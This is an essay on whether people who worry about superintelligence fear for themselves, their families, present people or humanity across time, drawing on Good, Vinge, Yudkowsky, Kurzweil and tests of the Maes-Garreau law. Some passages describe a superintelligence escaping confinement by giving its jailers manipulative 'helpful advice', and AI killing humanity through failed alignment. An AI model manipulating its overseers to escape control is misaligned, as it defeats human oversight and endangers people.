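# Whether people who worry about advanced AI fear for themselves or for humanity

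## What separates fear for oneself from concern for humanity?

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a predicted period in which machines become much more intelligent than people and change the world faster than people can foresee. The best-known account of how it might begin goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In this account, a machine that can improve its own design produces a more intelligent successor, which does the same, and each round goes faster than the last. This process could end in superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

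A superintelligence might cure every disease and reverse ageing, or it might kill everyone. The usual explanation for the second outcome is that its makers failed at alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Human extinction caused by AI is a standard example of an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The term also covers futures where people survive but can never recover what they have lost, for instance under a permanent tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in 2002, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), which attacks the ideas that grew up around it.

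An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who worry about it, so it is hard to tell whether they fear for themselves or for humanity. Someone in Norway who donates to fight malaria is almost certainly not protecting herself. But a campaigner against superintelligence may be trying to protect herself, her children, strangers around the world or future generations, and her campaign would look the same in each case.

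### Four things to fear for

A person who fears an AI catastrophe may fear for herself, for the people she loves, for everyone now alive, or for humanity across time. Most people presumably care about all four to some degree. They differ in how much each concern adds to their worry, and in which would keep them worried without the others.

Self-interested concern is concern for one's own survival and wellbeing. A thoroughly selfish person has reason to dread superintelligence, but also to want it soon, because if it goes well it might give her centuries of healthy life. Most dangers, such as nuclear war, give an ordinary person no reason to want them.

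Fear for one's family feels as personal as fear for oneself, but the two are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) explains that a desire for one's own pleasure is self-regarding and a desire for the welfare of others is not, so a father who would die to spare his daughter is not an egoist. He may still do little for strangers. The philosopher Gregory Kavka used the name "predominant egoism" for the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers the case where a person's own interests include the welfare of those she strongly cares about. An old man might then want superintelligence later than his own health would suggest, for his grandchildren's sake, and a young woman might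 want it sooner, for her parents' sake. Bostrom guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out.

Concern for present people covers everyone now alive, with oneself as one among billions. Concern for humanity across time adds the people who may live later. Some people want future generations to have good lives. Others want something like science or music to continue, without having anyone's welfare in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the survival of great art and the exploration of space as examples of things people desire neither for themselves nor for the wellbeing of others. Someone with such desires can fear for humanity without fearing for anyone in particular.

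The last two items on the list correspond to two views in ethics. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In the debate about AI, that usually means people now alive. The view often starts from two claims that many find intuitive, that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together they imply that a child who is never conceived has lost nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people who die in it, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. The impersonal view counts the value of the whole future, including the lives of people who may never exist, so the deaths of everyone now alive are a small part of what extinction destroys.

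The person-affecting view gives a stranger's life the same weight as one's own, so it is not a form of selfishness, and someone who holds it might die for strangers. It can still lead to the choice a selfish person would make, since both leave out people not yet born.

The impersonal view is closely related to longtermism. In a reply to Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill defines a weaker form of longtermism, in which protecting future generations should be a key moral priority of our time, and a strong form, in which it should be *the* key priority. Neither form requires anyone to stop caring about people alive today.

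### Motive, justification and appeal

People who argue about the fear of AI often confuse three questions: what motivates a person, what would justify the concern, and which appeal persuades others. Philosophers standardly separate the first two by distinguishing motivating reasons, for which somebody acts, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be her reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband owns a company that makes low-sugar drinks, and her bad motive would not weaken the case for the tax.

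Even if every researcher who warned of extinction from AI were only afraid of dying, extinction would be just as likely and just as bad. And a strong argument based on the interests of future generations does not show that the people who repeat it worry about those generations.

*My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk* (2022) distinguishes feeling personally threatened by AI from having a selfish reason to work on AI safety. The writer, a pseudonymous 23-year-old AI safety worker in the UK, combined a published forecast of when AI would match humans in general ability with a published estimate that its arrival would bring a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe. He put his chance of dying within about thirty years at 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from natural causes, which meant that if he did die in that time, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause. He calls the danger "a directly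 personal thing" and says that thinking of it this way helps to motivate him. But he thinks it probably doesn't justify the work on purely selfish grounds, because one person can change the risk so little. A commenter objected that the 41% shouldn't motivate anyone, because people who die young tend to die of whatever kills the young. By the same reasoning, a young man should care more about buses than about Alzheimer's disease. The objection seems right about the 41%, but a 3.7% chance of dying is still worth caring about.

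Concern for other people alive today, and not only for oneself or the distant future, can also justify work on existential risk. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) quotes an estimate that $10 billion might cut existential risk by one percentage point, which would save present lives about twenty times more cheaply than the best charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The next percentage point might cost $100 billion or more, which would make the work less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. If those guesses are roughly right, concern for present people justifies a good deal of the work, and how much more it justifies depends on the figures.

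People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these ultimate and instrumental desires. Someone may sincerely want humanity to survive, but only because they would die if it didn't. They could truthfully say they care about humanity's survival even though their underlying concern is for themselves.

Alexander addressed the third question, about appeal. He thought effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, were making a strong case needlessly hard to accept. He asked why they should begin with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000 when "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He added that philosophers who really are moved by the distant future should say so, but other listeners don't need a theory of future generations to want to stay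 alive.

MacAskill was not convinced that the personal pitch works better. He reported that longtermism and existential risk were received about equally well in message tests on the educated public, though the tests did not include a message about AI specifically. He also objected that an appeal to self-interest could get people's attention and still backfire. People who come to see AI as important for their own sake may decide that the danger is small compared with the "digital immortality of bliss" an aligned superintelligence could give them, and start pushing for faster development.

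### Where the motives come apart

MacAskill's objection holds only if a selfish person and a person who cares about humanity would sometimes want different things. They would in at least three situations, which can serve as tests. In the first, the catastrophe comes after one's own death. In the second, people now alive can have very long lives if they accept some risk of extinction. In the third, one lives on but humanity does not continue. The table gives the expected reaction of someone who cared about only one thing.

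| Concern only for | Catastrophe after one's death | Very long lives at some risk of extinction | One lives on, humanity does not continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | Indifference | Accepts a high risk, especially if old or ill | Contentment |
| Those one loves | Distress if they would still be alive | Depends on their age and health | Contentment if they live on too |
| Everyone now alive | Distress that shrinks as fewer of them remain | Accepts a fairly high risk | Contentment if they all live on |
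| Humanity across time | Distress, however late it comes | Accepts very little risk that waiting could remove | Distress |

The first test depends heavily on the date of the catastrophe. If a woman of eighty expects one in forty years, her distress may be for her grandchildren. If she expects it in two hundred years, when everyone now alive would be dead anyway, only the last row of the table predicts distress. In the thought experiment in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, the earth is destroyed thirty days after one's own death, which still puts one's grandchildren in danger. The London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* also describes a scenario of universal infertility, which kills nobody.

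Suppose a government can launch a superintelligence today with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or wait fifty years and launch it with a 1% chance. If it works, everyone alive at that moment gets a very long life. A selfish man of sixty should want the launch today, because he will almost certainly die during the wait. A selfish girl of ten has a harder choice. Someone who cares equally about everyone now alive should also want the launch today. It gives 80% of them, on average, the long life, and waiting does better only if more than about 81% survive the fifty years, because the later launch still has a 1% chance of failing. Fewer than that would survive, since Bostrom puts the average remaining lifespan at roughly forty years. (Under his own model, which leaves out the unborn, launching is worthwhile at far higher risks than this.) Someone who cares about humanity across time should wait,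 because waiting lowers the extinction risk by nineteen percentage points and loses fifty years of a future that might last for millions.

People's answers to such a gamble are harder to interpret than they appear from the table. A selfish person may refuse because she is cautious. As Bostrom remarks, few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once. A person devoted to humanity may accept because she thinks that waiting will not make the technology safer, or that something else will destroy civilization in the meantime. The test works only if everyone accepts the same probabilities.

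In the last test, a superintelligence keeps every person now alive healthy and happy for a thousand years, but no child is ever born again and at the end the last people die peacefully. Anyone who objects cannot be objecting out of fear for herself, because the living face no threat. But people would disagree about what counts as humanity continuing. If thinking machines carried on afterwards, some would feel that the important thing had survived and others that it had been lost. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished between "x-risk", for threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, including machines, and "hx-risk", for threats to humans.

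### How anyone could tell

The simplest evidence is what people say about their own motives. Its main weakness is that most people want to seem unselfish. Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade and would have said, if asked, that he wanted to save his comrades. An egoist can reply that the soldier was lying or deceiving himself, and really wanted to avoid years of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this may be true of some soldiers but finds no reason to believe it of all of them. Statements about AI can also be biased towards self-concern. A campaigner who follows Alexander's advice will talk about her own death because it persuades people, whatever her own motive.

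Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to look good, but small changes in wording can change the answers. MacAskill gives the example of "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn", which mean nearly the same thing but get very different reactions. Asking people how much they worry about extinction doesn't show whom they worry about. Their answers also depend on both their values and their beliefs about the facts. Two equally selfish people will disagree about whether to slow AI down if one thinks it will probably kill her and the other thinks it will probably cure her.

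Behaviour is useful evidence of motive because it requires some sacrifice, but it usually fits several motives at once. A job in AI safety may protect the future, but it also brings a salary, colleagues and standing among people whose opinion one values. Bostrom likewise lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons someone might have for hurrying superintelligence along. Doing nothing is also ambiguous, since a person may care very much but think she can't change anything.

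Choices between outcomes come closest to testing which motive a person has. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades studying whether people who help others are secretly helping themselves, using situations in which the two explanations predicted different behaviour. In one experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, students read notes from a lonely fellow student named Janet and could then offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would ever know if they refused. If they helped only to avoid disapproval, secrecy should have made them less generous, but it did not do so among students asked to imagine Janet's feelings. In another experiment, students watched a woman named Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Those who felt strong empathy tended to volunteer even when they were free to leave. But in a later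 version that described the shocks as clearly painful, students with strong empathy behaved much more like egoists.

Critics answered that a selfish wish to feel better could still explain the help, because students who walked away might have kept thinking about Elaine and stayed distressed. A later experiment on this point favoured Batson. His results count heavily against the idea that all help is selfish, but they concern sympathy for one visible person in trouble and may not apply to concern for people who do not exist yet. Researchers cannot stage an extinction, but they can ask people to choose between imaginary futures. However, a respondent who turns down a thousand years of life for the sake of unborn generations gives up nothing by choosing that answer.

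## What did the early writers on the singularity say was at stake?

I. J. Good, who gave the best-known account of self-improving machines, wrote about the fate of the whole species from the start. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he called the process an "explosion" and expected that people would not need to work afterwards. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

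Six years later, Good (1965) sounded more urgent. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, people who cite the paper almost always leave this sentence out. They prefer the passage where Good calls the machine the last invention that man need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So he saw danger both in building the machine too late and in building one that nobody could control.

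Good's opening sentence gives even someone with no interest in a longer life a reason to hurry. Several later writers also wanted the Singularity to come quickly, but that alone is poor evidence that they hoped to escape death.

### Vinge on survival and immortality

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "the Singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He asked whether anyone could guide events "so that we may survive", where "we" could mean his audience or the human species.

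He doubted that anyone could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also doubted that people could keep a superintelligence locked up. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers, and could communicate with them only a little, could probably still think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free within a few years of its own time. Strict rules built into the machine's mind would work no better, because they would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

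Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea, although Good had mentioned extermination in 1959. Vinge thought humanity might go extinct, but that this was perhaps not the scariest possibility. He pointed to the ways people treat animals, and imagined a world that still had uses for minds of roughly human ability. Some of these minds might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. These creatures might be the closest thing left to human beings. This fear is about what becomes of humanity, and it doesn't depend on any particular person being alive to suffer it.

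He also revealed some of his own feelings. After imagining a universe of benevolent gods who grant people's wishes, he added that one of his wishes might be to become one of those gods. He admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. The extra distance would be little comfort to someone who feared only for humanity, since the same thing would still happen to the species. The remark is only an aside, but it suggests that some of his unease was about living through these events himself.

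Vinge believed that if everything went well, people could achieve immortality, or at least live as long as the universe would permit. But he doubted that it would be what they hope for. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live for ever in any interesting sense, because within a few millennia it would only be repeating itself. A mind that does grow will eventually become so much greater than the original that it may have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. It would contain everything that person was, but only as a tiny part. So the selfish reason for wanting the Singularity is weaker than it looks, even in what Vinge called the "brightest and kindest world".

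In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky took up a related worry, that eternal life would be boring. He asked whether people would have to alter their minds to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years, and argued that at least one kind of activity would be fun without such changes. His argument answers the complaint about boredom better than the one about identity.

### Machine descendants and the date of arrival

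Some writers thought humanity could be replaced without everything being lost. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates of computing power Vinge cited, titled his 1988 book *Mind Children*. If intelligent machines are humanity's children, humanity could still have descendants after the biological species ends. A parent who expects to die can take comfort in descendants, but this won't console anyone who wanted to go on living.

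In his essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky hoped that knowledge of genes would let people correct or postpone many of the conditions of old age. But he thought that all biological organisms would most likely decline in the end. Anyone who agrees with him and wants to live indefinitely will need something other than a biological body.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put more weight on dates. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argued that people misjudge the future because they assume progress will continue at its present rate. He said technological change is exponential, meaning that a measure such as computing power grows by the same factor in each period. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter on his forecasts, quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress.

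A simple calculation shows why this would matter to a person hoping to benefit. Suppose that ending ageing takes 500 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. At a constant pace the cure arrives in 2500, far too late for anyone now alive. But if progress speeds up steadily enough to total 20,000 years over the century, its rate doubles about every nine and a half years and the cure arrives around 2050. A man of thirty in 2000 would then be eighty, so he would have a good selfish reason to look after his health in the meantime. (The 500 years is an invented figure, and a much larger one would still put the cure within the century.)

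Whether the cure comes a few decades sooner or later makes little difference to humanity across time, but it determines which people live to receive it. Whether Kurzweil's hopes shaped his predicted dates is a separate question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *The Singularity Is Far* why he had not spent his life worrying about the subject, and admitted that emotion and life experience coloured his own perceptions as much as Kurzweil's.

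### The early Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky became interested in the Singularity as a teenager and later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI. At different times he gave nearly every reason for caring about the Singularity.

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who wanted to transform human life through technology. His summary offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. In a later message, *Re: Singularity-worship*, he explained that he had been unable to work out the meaning of life, so he proposed to find it through the Singularity, since a greater mind might succeed. This motive is unusual because it concerns neither his own survival nor humanity's. In an exchange that Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded to the list in *Interim purpose*,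 a reader named Tim Freeman objected to making speed the goal.

That same month he wrote to a public figure who had praised nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, in *Fortune*, magazine. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, told him that human history would end in less than thirty years. His argument went as follows:

- Computers double in power every eighteen months. The human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and the computers of 1996 about 10<sup>12</sup>, a gap of roughly seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years.
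- Once computers do the research themselves, each doubling takes eighteen months of their own time. But they think twice as fast after every doubling, so on the calendar the doublings take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half.
- These intervals add up to three years, after which computing power goes to infinity. That puts the Singularity in about 2025.

He admitted that the argument was "totally implausible" as it stood because it was too optimistic in one respect and too pessimistic in another. The benefits he described were for individuals. He wrote that people could redesign their minds to think millions of times faster, and that there was no reason they should feel pain.

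In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he had grown up wanting to build his own planet and explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Reading Vinge gave him a new dream, but he now found it "suspiciously malleable" to his desires. He had been sure that superintelligences would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one. He now accepted that the only reward for his work might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race.

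Even so, he wanted to go ahead. He said his dedication would hardly change whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0% or 90%. He reasoned that every earlier generation had died, that humanity was certain to die within a billion years anyway, and that it might not be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. A man who was mainly afraid of dying would have little reason to write this. But accepting extinction is easier in a message to a mailing list than when it is about to happen, and he added that people might not die at all.

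*Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes Yudkowsky as calling the altruistic argument a supplement to a more basic one, that "we're dead meat" without some kind of transhuman intelligence very soon. Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself far beyond human ability. Den Otter's reply to the "dead meat" claim was "Not necessarily. Not all of us anyway." He wanted a space vehicle that could carry people out of harm's way. That is a perfectly sensible plan for someone concerned with his own survival, but it does nothing for the billions left behind.

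*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so prevented the Singularity permanently. Yudkowsky thought most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so a war that killed billions would therefore "probably count as at least a partial failure". He reserved complete failure for the loss of the future, although someone who cared only about people now alive would see billions of deaths as most of what there was to lose. He wanted AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

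### Godhood, grandparents and 150,000 deaths a day

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the fullest statement of his aims in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about. Singularitarians did not have to be altruists. They could be "in it for the godhood", provided they believed that godhood would be available to everyone else too. If they expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity, they had to expect it to exterminate them as well. Yudkowsky compared this with libertarianism, which people can support for purely selfish reasons as long as they want liberty for everyone and not only for themselves.

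His own reasons covered most of the possible concerns. He hoped for endless growth for every human being, "life without bound, without end". He wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that most of the survivors live lives of quiet desperation. He wanted to end child abuse, poverty, old age and every other evil permanently, which he said was how he got into the subject. Working on it also freed him from the guilt of living comfortably while others suffered, which he called a nice feeling. That feeling depended on his already caring about others, though an egoist might cite it as evidence of self-interest.

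He argued that delay would condemn many people then alive to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until the Singularity. He also gave what he called the survivalist reason. Somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and he thought it was better for the superintelligence to come first because it could have a conscience. In his view, delay would only postpone that choice. This argument would hold even if nobody then alive stood to benefit.

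Yudkowsky also had a younger brother, who died at nineteen. Yudkowsky's interest in defeating death began before this loss. According to All The Tropes' *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a fan-written wiki page, he already wanted immortality and advocated cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. His 1998 message fits this account, because it describes his dreams of immortality and mentions a little brother who was still growing up. The death may have made his search for immortality more personal, as the wiki suggests.

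### From speed to danger

Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about speed early on because he believed a superintelligence would know whether human lives have objective meaning. If they do, he reasoned in *Re: Singularity-worship*, it will therefore not kill us. If they don't, he did not, "ethically speaking", care what happened to them. By 1998 he still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but he no longer thought this guaranteed anyone's survival, because efficiency might require them to take people apart for their atoms.

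In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something designers had to build into an AI. He asked whether creating such a mind would benefit the world and described the features that would make it friendly. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, eventually described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Yudkowsky later called his early confidence folly and attributed it to a reluctance to accept that things could really turn out wrong.

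He may have cared about much the same things throughout. Someone who wants to save lives should hurry to build superintelligence if it is kind by nature, but hurrying may kill the people he wants to save if it is kind only when its makers solve a difficult problem. A move from speed to caution can therefore come from a change of mind about the facts, so it is weak evidence about whether he had become less selfish.

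LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* explains that the term first referred to activism for a singularity that would benefit humanity as a whole, and that others, including Kurzweil, later used it without implying Yudkowsky's principles. By then Yudkowsky was telling readers to forget the word "Singularity" because it had acquired so many unsavoury connotations.

### Would the person who hopes to live on survive?

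The young Yudkowsky dreamed of being uploaded, meaning that his mind would be transferred or copied into a computer, and walking through his favourite fictional worlds. The philosopher David Chalmers, who argued in 2010 that academics should take the singularity seriously, treated whether it would be good and whether a person would survive uploading as separate questions. A singularity could go very well for the world even if the people who had looked forward to it did not survive.

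One difficulty is whether an upload would be conscious. Consciousness is so poorly understood that it is hard to be confident either way. Chalmers holds that consciousness is central to what gives human lives meaning and value. He thinks that if all that remained of someone were an upload with no consciousness, that person would arguably not exist at all.

It is also unclear whether a conscious upload would be the same person. Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain without harming her and switches on the upload. The upload remembers her childhood and believes that it is her. But she is still alive and as mortal as before, and she might reasonably feel that she has gained a twin rather than a longer life. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the upload would be the same, and it isn't obvious that she would have gained anything more.

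For a selfish person, almost everything depends on whether uploading kills the person uploaded. The question matters just as much on the person-affecting view, because if it does, uploading everyone would kill everyone, however happy their copies were. On the impersonal view, a world of happy, conscious uploads could be as good as a world of the original people, or better. Vinge's worry about immortality raises the same problem, but with a person who gradually turns into somebody else over thousands of years.

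### The stated motives compared

The table lists the main gains and losses that three of these writers named. An empty cell means only that the passages discussed here do not mention that kind of concern.

| Text | The writer and those close to him | People in general | Humanity or intelligence as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959, and Good, 1965 | | No more need to work | Survival or extermination of the human race |
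| Vinge, 1993 | Becoming a "god"; unease at living so close to the event | Very long lives; kind treatment of those who stay unaltered | Extinction, or a degraded remnant of human minds |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | | Faster minds and an end to pain | |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Earlier hopes of immortality, which he no longer counts on | | Giving birth to something greater than humanity |
| Yudkowsky, *Plan*, 2000 | | Avoiding billions of deaths | Survival of intelligent life |
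| Yudkowsky, *Principles*, 2000 | Keeping his grandparents alive; relief from guilt | Ending 150,000 deaths a day | Creating superintelligence before a superweapon |

Vinge and Yudkowsky both state personal and collective motives, often within a few paragraphs. The *Principles* needs the most careful reading because Yudkowsky wrote it partly to keep a movement united. Some transhumanists regarded selfishness as the foundation of ethics, and he said this was why he took care not to criticise it. His willingness to accept selfish allies is therefore good evidence about the motives of the people he hoped to recruit, but much weaker evidence about his own.

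## Is belief in a coming singularity a wish to escape death?

Several early writers on the Singularity hoped it would let people live for centuries. Some critics argue that this hope is the real reason anyone believes the Singularity is coming. In their view, people who no longer expect God to save them from death have persuaded themselves that a machine will arrive in time to do it.

### Scripture, biography and ideology

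The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made this case in the most detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from this world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and belief that people will live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books on robotics, in which Moravec and Kurzweil complain that the body learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, and expect people to escape it by uploading their minds. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that they consider this outcome inevitable, as the older writers considered God's plan, and expect the dead to return as simulations.

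Geraci's main evidence is the resemblance between the texts, though *Apocalyptic AI* also draws on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the two sets of books share a motive. Geraci thinks the robotics authors use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority, which is a claim about what persuades readers. And when Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death, he sounded more upset about the lost knowledge than afraid for himself.

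Geraci also compares the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow natural and manufactured objects to be sacred. When Japanese factories first introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In this tradition, robots join the human world rather than offer a way out of it. People in Japan also face death, so if Geraci is right about the contrast, fear of death can't fully explain the Western hope for a singularity.

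The science writer Adam Becker relies more on biography. In "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he describes how Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged fifty-seven, when Kurzweil was twenty-two. Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's belongings. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew his father to produce a re-creation he can talk to. "I've made an issue of overcoming death," he told *Rolling Stone*. If he dies too soon, he wants robots to scan his frozen body and bring a version of him back.

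This is good evidence about Kurzweil, who says that his father's death started his interest in future technology, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. Becker doesn't claim that fear of death explains the whole movement. He says the "real appeal" of the Singularity is the promise that enough computing power will solve every human problem. The publisher's description of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025) gives another motive, saying that Silicon Valley's obsession with escaping death is about "oligarchic power". A billionaire could want both power and immortality, but evidence that he wants power doesn't show that he fears death.

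The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. On DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which introduces their 2024 paper, they argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, comes from a set of values with roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement. Their evidence includes the history of these ideologies and a table of the people and organisations connected with each.

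Immortality is only one of these movements' promises. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, mentions indefinitely long lives alongside new senses and extraordinary mathematical ability, and doubts whether the label explains anything. The label is particularly unhelpful for understanding motive because it groups an Extropian who has paid to have his body frozen with a longtermist who worries about people a million years from now. In a note on the paper's claims, Globaia also stresses that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, so an ideology can shape the whole field without being any particular engineer's reason for joining it.

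### Do people expect to be saved just in time?

If the wish to survive drives belief in the Singularity, it should affect the dates that people predict. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues, all of them men, hoped to move their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI could quickly invent a way to do this, so they only had to live until it was built.

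In 1993 Maes gave a talk in Austria called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes an account of the talk by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. According to Brooks, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the transfer of minds into silicon. She then compared each predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy, and found that the years matched for all of them.

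Nobody can check this result, because Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data. Brooks doesn't say how many people she included or how close the years had to be to count as a match. Seventy was also a rather low estimate of lifespan, since a healthy man of forty could expect to live longer.

Kelly turned the observation into a general rule and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed a similar hope about other technologies. According to the Maes-Garreau law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. This is looser than what Maes reported. A man of thirty who expects superintelligence in ten years fits the law, but he can expect to live for decades after that. Dates just before the predictor's expected death are more suspicious, because one would expect them from people who know the technology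 is difficult and move their predictions only early enough to live to see it.

Whether Kurzweil's predictions offer him an escape from death depends on which date is used. He predicts the Singularity for 2045, when he would be about ninety-seven, an age he might not reach. But he has also said that from 2029, when he will be about eighty-one, medicine will give people back at least a year of life for every year that passes. If so, he needs to live only until 2029. Yudkowsky, as a teenager, predicted a Singularity in about 2025, when he would be in his mid-forties. He could have chosen a date decades later and still expected to live to see it.

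Kelly also collected predictions himself. In half of them, the Singularity came before the forecaster's death, but only if every forecaster lived to be a hundred, which is weak support for a law about most predictions. He also offered an explanation unrelated to fear, that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone and so place the events they can imagine before then. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* offered another explanation, that people who think AI is near are more likely to talk about it in public.

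### Testing the law

The first serious test was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human abilities. Armstrong turned each into a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range.

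For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live, so they calculated the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death. For example, if a woman who could expect to live until 2040 predicted AI in 2037, the gap was three years and she would be saved just in time, but if she predicted 2060, she would miss it by twenty years.

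Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. *AI timeline predictions* reports that an earlier analysis of the same database found 6 out of 37 (16%). If Maes's result held for human-level AI, nearly all the predictions should have been in that range, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false in their data.

They did not say how many predictions would land there by chance, which matters for ruling out a weaker effect. If the gaps were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about nine of the 55 would fall within five years of it. If they were spread evenly over a century, the figure would be five or six. Twelve is somewhat more than either, so a slight tendency to predict a last-minute rescue is possible. The predictions aren't all independent, however. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and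 Sotala 2012*, points out that Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and others appear in the database more than once. (The error in her title concerns a comparison of experts with non-experts and does not affect the lifespan test.)

The data better fit a habit of predicting AI in about twenty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed it between sixteen and twenty-five years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala mention the common explanation that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but comes too late to embarrass him during his career. This motive is also selfish, but it is unrelated to immortality. A sixty-year-old who says "twenty years" because everyone says it will fit the Maes-Garreau law by accident.

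AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the database to test whether older people expect AI sooner. If everyone expected to die at eighty and predicted that AI would arrive that year, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions. AI Impacts notes that either the law has very little effect on these predictions or something else is hiding it.

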